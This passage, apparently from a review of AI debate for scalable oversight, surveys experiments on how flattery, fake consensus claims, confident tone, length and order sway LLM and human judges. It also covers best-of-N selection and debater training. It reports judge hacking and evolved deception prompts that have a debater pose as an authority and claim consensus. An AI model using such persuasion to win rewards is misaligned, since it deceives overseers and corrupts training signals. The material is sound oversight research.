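Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, ran such a test on 14 model judges. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked them. The experimenters then added one of seven kinds of persuasive phrase. These included flattery of the judge and claims that most people agreed, that an expert had validated the solution, or that it matched the judge's past assessments. The judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the phrase.

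For the four judges reported in most detail, the phrases raised the average score in 117 of 168 combinations of judge, benchmark and phrase. The appeal to past assessments worked best, with an average rise of 3.55% where it worked. The largest rise from a single phrase was 8%, when GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two kinds of phrase raised scores more, by up to 10.6% for one Qwen judge.

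GPT-4o was harder to sway. The largest rise in its scores was 4.2%, and claims of majority support lowered them on all six benchmarks. Averaging only the successful combinations exaggerates the effect of a typical phrase, but a debater in training would also learn to use only the phrases that work on its particular judge.

Style still swayed the judge when it compared two solutions. Over 100 pairs, adding appeals to past assessments to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%. The phrases seem to have mattered most when the judge otherwise had little preference between the solutions. A graded reward would also respond to such small preferences.

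Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some phrases but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the bias, because the persuasive language carried over into the judge's justification. This matters for debate, where many judges now reason first.

Hwang and colleagues tested the phrases only in wrong solutions. The same phrases might raise the scores of correct solutions just as much, so the results show that style affects these judges' scores, but not whether it helps wrong solutions more than correct ones.

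### Assured and hedged wording

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) comes closest to the constructed example. It made one candidate's wording more assertive and measured the change in the probability of the outcome. With an ordinary judging prompt, the shift was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the model. With γ = 7, shifts of this size would give the assertive version a target preference of 0.57 to 0.68. The shift also varied with the judging procedure, from at most 0.02 under one the paper calls PBP to between 0.08 and 0.14 under another called SCoT.

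Hedging can lower a judge's rating. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models rate job interviews with identical technical content in a hedged or a confident tone. Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least basic competence in 7 of the 11 confident interviews but only 2 of the 11 hedged ones. The sample is tiny, and if the ratings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A debater rewarded by a judge that favors a confident tone would learn to leave out honest expressions of doubt.

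*Style over Substance?* (2026) ran a larger test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed 126 research papers rewritten in high-confidence and low-confidence wording. The wording had a large and statistically significant effect on the reviews under the standard prompt and three shorter neutral prompts. Whether the English sounded native made no difference unless the prompt told the reviewer to give weight to style. Because one aspect of style can affect a judge when another does not, experimenters have to test each separately.

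*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations moved the judges about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive ones, so a filter that removed emphatic wording would leave much of this effect in place.

### How confidently the judge is wrong

Because debate rewards use the judge's confidence, a confident mistake does more harm than a hesitant one. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, propose a measure that takes this into account, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR). In each of their single-turn debates, one speaker explains the correct answer neutrally and another argues forcefully for a false one. If cᵢ is the judge's confidence in its verdict in debate i, and wᵢ is 1 when the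 verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise, then

CW-POR = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ.

Suppose a judge is wrong in three debates out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and right in the other seven, with a confidence of 0.5. Its unweighted error rate is 30%, but its CW-POR is 2.7/6.2, or 44%. Agarwal and Khanna calculate each confidence, cᵢ, by dividing the judge's stated confidence rating by 5 and multiplying the result by its token probability, so a rating of 4 with a token probability of 0.92 gives 0.74.

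The experiment used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. In each debate, the same model played both speakers and the judge. The word limit for answers ranged from 30 to 300. For most models, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate (CW-POR) was lowest at 90 to 120 words, and above that range the results differed between models. The paper suggests that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

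The experiment cannot isolate the effect of style, because the forceful speaker always argued for the false answer and the neutral speaker always argued for the true one. A judge that did not know the answer would also make many mistakes. Separating the effect of style from the judge's ignorance would require debates in which both speakers were neutral and debates in which the forceful speaker was right. The speakers also did not rebut each other, so the experiment did not test debate's main defence against persuasion.

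### Are newer judges harder to sway?

Most of these judges are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on current models and counted how many verdicts per 100 changed beyond the number expected by chance. The average across the tests was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o, and the median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7.

Newer judges have improved on some tests. A bandwagon cue, which suggests that most people favour one answer, changed 15 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, it changed 6 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3 for the much older GPT-4o. Since the overall median is no better than GPT-4o's figure, an experimenter should test the particular judge rather than assume that a newer one resists style.

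### Order and length in debates

Khan and colleagues examined these biases in debates. To test the effect of length, they held a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo argued with targets of 100, 200 or 300 words. Elo ratings rose with the word target. The researchers concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments even when the shorter ones were better, though a longer speech also has room for more evidence.

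The judges' verdicts also depended on which debater appeared as A and which as B. The bias was largest for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Base, a model without chat training, always chose A. The researchers had expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 0.5 whenever swapping the debaters reversed its verdict. Its confidence tended to be lower in those debates, but in 25% of cases it remained over 98% confident even as it reversed its decision.

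They used three controls:

- **Swapped order.** Averaging the judge's scores over both orders removes the advantage of position. But if a debater gets 0.98 in one order and 0.02 in the other, the average of 0.5 contains no information about which side argued better.
- **Word limits.** Debaters aimed for 100 words, and a program rejected speeches outside the range of 70 to 150. It generated three candidates for each speech needed, and shortened overlong ones if too few qualified. Consultants had twice the allowance, so that debates and consultancies were equally long.
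- **Verified quotations.** The judge sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, so the labels helped only as far as the judge heeded them.

The debaters also spoke simultaneously in each round, so neither had the last word. None of these measures controls for tone, and two 100-word speeches can differ greatly in how confident they sound.

### Manipulating human judges

Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of test to people. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the stories. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four techniques: returning repeatedly to its opening point (anchoring), fallacious reasoning, needless jargon, or a longer speech with an extra reason. The researchers applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the false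 side in others. There were 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones, and 369 people each judged one.

People chose the manipulated side in 174 of 297 judgments (58.6%), which is 8.6 points above the 50% expected if the manipulation had no effect (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest was for longer speeches, which also contained an extra reason that may have persuaded people instead of the length. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the effect would probably be smaller without this selection.

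The techniques did not clearly favour falsehood with either people or the six models. People identified the culprit in 51% of the plain debates and 52% of the manipulated ones. But their accuracy was close to chance even without the techniques, and only 72 people judged plain debates, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The models chose the side accusing the culprit in 54% of verdicts on plain debates, 78% when that side used a technique and 28% when its opponent did. The selection inflates both shifts, but they are nearly equal in size. The effect looks more like noise in the reward than a reversal of it, although training on that reward would still teach debaters to use the techniques.

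Few people recognised the manipulation. After giving their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the technique. Of the people who identified the side, 48% had chosen it, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the technique may have protected them, or they may have called the side biased because they had already rejected it. They were no better than the others at finding the culprit, and people who knew the technique by name were just as likely to choose the side that used it.

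Each additional point on a seven-point confidence scale was associated with 19% higher odds that the judge had chosen the manipulated side, though this result was barely statistically significant. If the association holds up, weighting verdicts by confidence would slightly increase the reward for manipulation.

The study also reports that people were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. This is weak evidence that speaking first helps, because each story was run in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from the difficulty of the story.

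### Can an opponent expose empty assurance?

Defenders of debate reply that an opponent can point out when a confident claim has no support. Khan and colleagues told debaters to mention when an opponent's argument lacked quotations, and Carro and colleagues told theirs to point out flaws, but also to use persuasive rhetoric. Whether judges heed these objections is a harder question.

Khan and colleagues found mixed evidence that rebuttals help. In their debates, the debater with the false answer found it harder to convince GPT-4-Turbo as the rounds went on, as we would expect if rebuttals worked. But extra rounds did not raise judge accuracy, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after two rounds. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had not answered the opponent adequately. Better rebuttals might have changed some of these verdicts, but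 poor choice of quotations was a factor in 67% of the wrong verdicts.

Liu and colleagues suggest that rhetoric works even when an opponent can respond, but their design does not really test this. They added a technique to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so no debater ever objected to the jargon or the fallacies.

Instructions to the judge are a poor substitute for an opponent. Kenton and colleagues included the line "Ignore persuasive language" in one judge prompt, for a version without a critic, but Hwang and colleagues found a similar instruction only partly effective. Such instructions can even make a judge's verdicts worse. When Elasky and colleagues removed the sceptical wording from their judge's prompt, the smaller judge's macro-F1 rose by 8 points in consultancy but only 1.4 in debate. The larger judge's scores hardly changed in either format. The verdicts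 depended less on the prompt when an opponent was present, which is modest evidence in debate's favour, though the test varied the judge's instructions and not a speaker's tone.

A direct test would extend the constructed example. After the assured tone has raised the judge's probability for the false answer to 0.60, the opponent objects that the claim has no support. Suppose the judge then lowers the probability to 0.45, which cancels the effect of the tone. The experimenter next adds the same objection to a speech whose claim is supported by a verified quotation. If the probability for that speech's answer also falls by 0.15, the judge is accepting the objection without checking it, and debaters can gain by making it every time. If the probability falls only for the unsupported speech, the judge is responding to the evidence. None of the experiments above made this comparison.

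## Trying out the reward with best-of-N sampling before training

Best-of-N sampling gives an experimenter some idea of what behavior a reward would encourage, without training a debater. If the judge scores confident-sounding speeches higher than well-supported ones, best-of-N sampling will select the confident-sounding speeches, and training on the same scores would probably make them more common at first.

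### How selection imitates training

Discarding low-scoring speeches makes high-scoring ones more likely, as reinforcement learning does. Take a pool of N speeches, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). A program draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-ranked. The chance that it keeps the speech of rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. Their difference is the chance that the best draw has rank r.

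With a pool of 50 speeches and n = 1, each speech has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the top-scoring speech has a chance of 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The top five together have a 65% chance, and the bottom half together has a 0.1% chance. A larger n therefore corresponds to stronger training pressure, and the experimenter can calculate the result for many values of n from one scored pool.

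The next example applies the formula to four solutions to one problem, with n = 4. The scores are invented.

| Solution | Score without a critic | Chance of selection | Score after a critique | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but assured | 0.9 | 68% | 0.4 | 6% |
| Correct, clear | 0.8 | 25% | 0.8 | 68% |
| Correct, hesitant | 0.6 | 6% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Wrong, clumsy | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 0.4% |

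A random choice would be correct half the time. Picking the highest-scoring solution without a critic raises the average score from 0.65 to 0.85 but cuts proposer accuracy to 31%, a small-scale example of judge hacking. If a critique exposes the error in the confident-sounding solution, the same selection method raises accuracy to 94%.

### The first strong evidence that persuasion helps

In early 2024, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling in debates about a story hidden from the judge, to test whether more persuasive debaters help the judge find the truth. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 32 candidate speeches, and GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story either, scored them by the log-probability it gave to the debater's answer.

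Both debaters spoke at the same time, so the selector had no opposing speech to read. The experimenters gave it a placeholder in which the opponent only asserted that its own answer was best. The score therefore measured how convincing a speech was against almost no opposition. In one example from the paper, two candidates both looked like near-certain winners, with log-probabilities of −0.00015 and −0.048 (probabilities of 0.9998 and 0.95).

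The researchers built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N, and some revised a draft after a critic suggested improvements. A tournament on 291 questions gave each debater an Elo rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

Debaters with higher Elo ratings made judges more accurate. They were more persuasive on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they defended the true answer. With best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the model judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it answered without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without help.

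In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as n rose, and consultants defending false answers gained more than those defending true ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for false ones, including by making them more deceptive. The contrast with debate suggests that persuasiveness helps the judge only when someone is arguing the other side.

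Selection also seems to have favoured arguments with more evidence. For every model, the best-of-N debaters used more verified quotations on average than the same model did without best-of-N sampling. When the story supports the correct answer better than the wrong one, relying on quotations should help the debater defending the correct answer.

The link between Elo and accuracy is weaker evidence about training than it first appears. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than anything else, so the trend across 20 debaters partly reflects differences between strong and weak models. A capable model may find better quotations even if nobody has selected its speeches for persuasiveness. The trend persisted among the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, but that comparison still mixes two models.

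The trend was weaker when GPT-4-Base selected the speeches and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Persuasiveness also stopped improving after best-of-16, possibly because the best-of-32 debater sampled at a higher temperature.

Some debaters conceded when they had to defend a false answer, which the researchers attribute to training for honesty. A concession tells the judge which answer is right, so the debate no longer tests whether debating can expose a lie. The researchers reduced the problem by using the most tempting wrong answers and revising their prompts. They warn against tuning debaters for judge accuracy because that would reward concessions.

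A smaller test with human judges partly supported the ratings. The judges were less accurate with Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (−60) than with GPT-4-Turbo (141). But the results for Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were very similar despite the 139-point gap, which suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

### A weaker trend on other tasks

Khan and colleagues had little success with debate when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten datasets, all except TruthfulQA.

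Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested the persuasion trend more broadly, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They rated five debaters on single opening speeches, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the tasks with a text hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters again led to higher judge accuracy. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy varied less. The researchers attribute this to the judge being able to partly ignore the debaters when it can see the whole problem, instead of having to rely on them.

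*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used a similar set-up on TruthfulQA and found that success depended on the judge's general ability and very little on the debaters' ability. The debaters' stable win rate eases concerns about manipulation, but it also means that stronger debaters did little to inform the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debaters that used best-of-4 sampling with debaters that used no selection. Selection seemed to raise Elo but did not significantly raise judge accuracy, which they call a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. However, the debater model itself compared the four speeches and picked the most persuasive, so the test is weak evidence about rewards based on a weaker judge's confidence. Choosing among four speeches also applies only light optimization pressure.

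Their results for open debate are more directly relevant to training. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the model had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, but also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

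Judge accuracy can hide this benefit, as the OpenTrust example showed. If the model chooses correctly 84% of the time, a judge that always agrees is right 84% of the time, while one that accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones is right only 79% of the time. But the second judge rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, which gives the model an incentive to choose them.

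The researchers took existing debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's direct answer, so the debaters did not choose their sides. A debater told that it was defending its own view might have argued differently. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. This would help the judge when the model's belief is right, but it could make a mistaken belief harder to reject.

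### Selecting solutions and critiques together

Selection in the 2024 experiments changed speeches for fixed answers. Arcadia Alignment instead let the proposer write its own solutions and measured whether selection made those solutions more accurate. It also gave the critic a selection process of its own, so that a solution had to survive real objections. Most of the main results use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

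1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each. This produces a tree with 2,500 pairs.
2. The judge reads each pair and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. The program reads the probability of "yes" from the two answer tokens. Call this score J(a, c) for solution a and critique c.
3. For each solution, the program ranks the critiques so that the one with the lowest J comes top. It then uses the selection formula with m draws to give each critique a probability.
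4. The solution's value is its average score under those probabilities, V(a) = Σ P(c) × J(a, c).
5. The program ranks the 50 solutions by V and applies the formula again with n draws.
6. Proposer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions.

As n and m grow, the procedure approaches the ideal form of the game, in which the proposer picks the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. The experimenter can also raise n and m separately. With m = 1, the critic writes only one critique, so there is no selection, and comparing this with m = 10 shows what optimising the critic adds.

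Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs). It chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in roughly 5% to 60% of attempts, so that selecting among sampled answers could improve accuracy.

With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised the win rate on LiveCodeBench but lowered accuracy, as in the four-solution example. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. So a weak judge's confidence can be a useful reward on one task and a harmful one on another.

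Adding a critic reduced the damage on LiveCodeBench and in Lean, where the proposer won less often but was right more often. Because the extra text in a debate might help by itself, the researchers also tried giving the proposer as many additional thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

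### Does the critic need optimising?

Optimising the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. An ordinary critic with a hostile prompt did about as well as one optimised by selection, which is surprising because the original argument for debate depends on two strong opponents.

Results varied between questions in ways the average doesn't show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selection favoured critics that found numerical counterexamples, and accuracy rose. On another question, even the most damaging critique contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic made the result worse.

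One example from Arcadia Alignment shows what the judge was rewarding. A random walk starts at the centre of a star with N arms of length M, and the program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposer's formula is N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length one. A weak critique also gives 6 as the true value, and the judge leaves the solution's score at 0.59. A stronger critique gives 4 as the true value, and the judge lowers the score to 0.

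Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but both critiques get the arithmetic wrong. The first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average, so the true value is 5. The strong critique is right that the formula fails on this input, but for the wrong reason. The judge had only one token to answer in and probably didn't check the number. The critic might have received just as high a reward for making the same confident miscalculation about a correct formula.

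The null result may have occurred because the proposer was not under enough pressure to find solutions that fool an ordinary critic. The critics also worked without private reasoning, so they often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

Another explanation is that the unoptimised critic was already stronger than its name suggests. With m = 1, a solution's value is the average score over all 50 critiques, which is much less noisy than the score from a single critique. A follow-up analysis posted with the study separated the effects of averaging and selection. Averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging ones added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A trainer who can generate several critiques per solution might do better to average their scores than to use only the harshest critique.

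Sampling noise also limits the conclusion. At n = 10, the selected solution is one of the five highest-scoring of the 50 solutions 65% of the time, and at n = 20 this rises to 88%. Results under strong selection therefore depend on a few solutions, each judged using only a few critiques. Arcadia Alignment's confidence intervals were too wide to detect a small benefit from optimising the critic, and the researchers say their results don't settle the question.

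### When a rebuttal hurts

In the longest version, the proposer answered each critique, with 20 rebuttals per critique. Rebuttals raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. On the Lean proofs, they lowered accuracy, while the proposer's win rate rose more than before. Optimising the rebuttals added little, as with the critic.

A plausible reason for the harm is that the prompt forbade the proposer to concede. A Lean proof fails if any step doesn't compile, and the judge couldn't run it, so a fluent explanation of why each step should work could persuade the judge to accept a broken proof. In a programming problem, the judge can follow a rebuttal that traces the code on a small input. The study did not test this possible reason.

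Other experiments have had mixed results with rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made little difference (*When does debate help a weak judge?*). In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found a rebuttal more useful when the judge was weaker.

With 28 questions, one or two unusual problems can shift the average for a whole task. But the general pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for another 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved. On LiveCodeBench, letting the judge reason before answering raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. These checks make the benefit of a critic more credible than the harm from rebuttals, which appeared on only one kind of task.

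A larger study would be expensive. The version with rebuttals needs about 52,500 calls to the debater model per question, which cost about $500, and each further round multiplies the number of calls.

### Evolving prompts for persuasion or truth

Selection can also be applied to debaters' prompts. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts for debates about stories hidden from the judge. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using the prompts competed, the researchers dropped the worse half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. In one family, used as a control, they kept the worst prompts instead.

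The researchers ran this process with two goals. The persuasion goal favored prompts whose debater won the judge's confidence, while the truth goal favored pairs of prompts for which the judge reached the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters played every role.

The main measure was the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used for evolution minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means the prompts suit the old questions better than new ones. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the smallest and largest question sets.

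| Model | Questions | Evolved for persuasion | Evolved for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 |
| 32B | 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 72B | 3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 7B | 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32B | 100 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72B | 100 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Reedi and colleagues conclude that the pressure to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better, but the gaps in accuracy between old and new questions are weak support for this. Evolution for truth uses the answer key for the old questions, so it can fit the peculiarities of those questions, especially when there are only three. Evolution for persuasion never uses the key, so its accuracy would probably be about the same on old and new questions even if the method were useless.

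Accuracy on new questions is more relevant, and by that measure the persuasion prompts often matched or beat the truth prompts. This is encouraging for tasks without an answer key, because the persuasion prompts did not need one.

Persuasiveness and accuracy also rose together. In one run with the 7B model and ten questions, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions was 0.89. But this calculation included the deliberately bad prompts, and a group that scores low on both measures can produce a high correlation even if the measures are only loosely related among good debaters.

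Longer optimisation may favour deceptive prompts. In an example run with 100 questions, rationality prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The evolved deception prompts printed in the paper tell the debater to pose as the leading authority and claim a broad consensus. The published debate prompts mention no program that checks quotations, so an invented claim would have been hard for the judge to detect. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

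### What selection cannot show

Best-of-N can only pick from what the starting model already writes, and it makes no output more than N times as likely as before. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that always convinces the judge. Best-of-10 would select it about once in 1,000 attempts. An experiment that samples 50 solutions to each of 28 questions would probably miss the trick, since the chance that any of those solutions contains it is only 13%.

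Reinforcement learning can build on its own results. If each stage of training multiplied the odds of the trick by ten, four stages would raise its frequency from one solution in 10,000 to one in two. Useful skills can grow in the same way, so a critic that rarely finds a valid counterexample might learn to find them regularly. A null result from selection therefore does not show that training the critic would be pointless.

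Selection also treats each question separately, whereas changing a model's weights after one question affects its answers to all the others. Suppose a phrase raises the judge's score by 0.02 on every question. In a pool whose scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, the phrase would rarely decide which solution wins. But training would favor the phrase slightly on each of thousands of questions, so using it could become a habit. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't be used to study this kind of universal judge-hacking. Evolved prompts can reveal some of these habits, because one prompt applies to every question, but only those that an instruction can produce.

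For these reasons, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If accuracy falls at n = 10, the judge already prefers wrong solutions that the model readily writes, and training would probably lead the model to them too. If accuracy rises, the reward has passed only a mild test. Arcadia Alignment cites earlier work in which win rate and accuracy followed similar curves under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning went further along them. The slope at the highest n therefore matters. Some of Arcadia Alignment's own accuracy curves were starting to bend downwards, even with a critic.

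## Training debaters to defend assigned answers

Anthropic (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) went beyond best-of-N sampling and trained debaters to defend assigned answers. Both teams used two-choice questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read, and had the debater argue for the false answer half the time.

The models in these experiments are now old, and the main training studies since then let a model write its own answer. But the two experiments help show whether judge accuracy rises because the judge gets better at reading debates or because the debaters get better at informing it. These effects look alike in a table of results.

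### Anthropic's joint training

Anthropic's debater was a fine-tuned version of Claude 2. It wrote one speech for each answer without seeing the opposing speech, because earlier models had tended to ignore their opponents and lose coherence in longer debates. Each speech therefore had to anticipate objections. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers also trained the judge. On some of the training questions, they showed it the debater's latest speeches and trained it to predict the correct answer. As a control, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions, showing it only the question and the two answers. They used 1,586 questions for training and 500 others for testing.

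| Training steps | Judge that read the speeches | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge was right much more than half of the time, so the wording of the questions and answers must contain clues to the correct answer. But training did not improve its accuracy on new questions. The judge that saw the speeches gained 4.6 points, and its lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to about 11. Its gain therefore came from learning to read the speeches rather than from learning which kinds of answer tend to be correct.

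The debaters were training at the same time as the judge, but this gain is due only to the judge's training. Each figure in the table is an average over the same collection of debaters, taken from different stages of training and with different amounts of best-of-N sampling, so only the judge changes from row to row.

To find how much the debaters affected the judge's accuracy, the researchers held the judge fixed and varied the debaters' strength. Training had clearly made the debaters more persuasive, since it raised their Elo ratings, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. But a debater's rating was not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy. The researchers thought the most likely reason was the models' limited abilities.

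They also matched debaters of unequal strength, and judge accuracy dropped sharply when the stronger debater had the false answer. The judge from step 50 held up notably better than the earlier ones, but a large enough gap in skill could still outweigh the advantage of having the true answer. Self-play avoids such mismatches on average, though a model may still be better at defending one side of a particular question.

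### Why train the judge?

Before the researchers trained the judge, the debater learned a formula that raised its score without adding evidence. When defending false answers, it opened by granting that the other choice might appear correct at first glance, then said that a closer look favoured its own. The formula stopped being a problem once the judge was learning too.

A hypothetical example shows why labels help here. Suppose the formula appears in 80% of speeches for false answers and 20% of speeches for true ones, independently in each speech. If only one speech in a debate contains it, the odds are 16 to 1 that this speech defends the false answer. A judge trained on the correct answers will learn to lower its confidence in such speeches, so using the formula will lose the debater reward. If the formula were equally common on both sides, the judge would learn to ignore it.

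This defence needs questions with known answers, which are missing in the cases debate is meant for. To get around this, Anthropic's researchers proposed training the judge and debater on tasks with an answer key, freezing the judge, and then continuing to train the debater on a new kind of task. If judge accuracy rose on the new task too, the judge's skill would have carried over. But after the freeze, the debater could look for new formulas, and the judge could no longer learn to discount them.

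Another difficulty is that the judge learns from speeches about the debater's training questions, which may differ from its speeches about new ones. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a system for detecting scam videos that addresses this by splitting the training videos in half. A debater trained on one half writes the debates for the other, so the judge learns only from arguments about videos the debater has not trained on. The judge also practises on a quarter of the videos without a debate, which teaches it to decide unaided.

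Training the judge may also shrink debate's advantage over consultancy. Anthropic had no consultancy baseline, but later image experiments that extended Irving and colleagues' pixel game included one. With a frozen judge and agents that optimised against it as hard as they could, the agent named the right class 5 to 23 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. When the judge had trained on the evidence that agents actually selected, no form of debate did meaningfully better than consultancy, so in that setting the opponent helped mainly when the judge couldn't learn from its mistakes. The judges were small image classifiers and there were no verbal arguments, so the result may not hold for language models.

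### Arnesen's experiment with a frozen judge

Arnesen and colleagues kept their fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge fixed while they trained the debater, so any change in judge accuracy had to come from the speeches.

The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that could take in a whole story. It first learned the format by imitating 2,574 speeches, about a fifth of them by human debaters and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo. It then went through two rounds of the modified DPO described earlier, with the judge's probability as the reward. Each debate had two turns, with both debaters speaking simultaneously in each. The researchers trained a consultant in much the same way, but with no opponent. They tested both on 433 hard questions, excluding any whose story had appeared in the training transcripts.

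Training made the debater much more persuasive. Its estimated win rate against the average checkpoint (a saved copy from some stage of training) rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the starting version in 82.5% of their debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward did not depend on which answers were true. Since the debater had learned to defend both sides, this increase means that its case for the true answer improved more than its case for the false one. Consultancy training also made the consultant more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

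A four-point gain on 433 questions is about 17 extra correct verdicts. The paper reports a p-value below one in a million, which one debate per question could not have produced. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, a sign test would give a p-value of about 15 in a million. The calculation must have used more judgments, perhaps from the intermediate checkpoints or from repeated debates. Judgments about the same question tend to agree, so treating them as independent would overstate the certainty. The trend was also significant on easy and hard questions separately, which is somewhat reassuring, but I would not put much weight on the exact p-value.

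### What the consultancy baselines isolate

The judge's accuracy depended on how much of each side's case it saw, and in what form. The table gives averages over all checkpoints. To sort the questions by difficulty, the researchers let the starting debater choose which answer to defend. They called a question easy if the debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and hard otherwise.

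| Format | What the judge reads | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches, in separate runs | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

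In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores each consultant alone and a program combines the scores. If the judge gives answer A a probability of p(A) after hearing A's consultant, and answer B a probability of p(B) after hearing B's, the combined probability of A is

(p(A) + 1 − p(B)) / 2.

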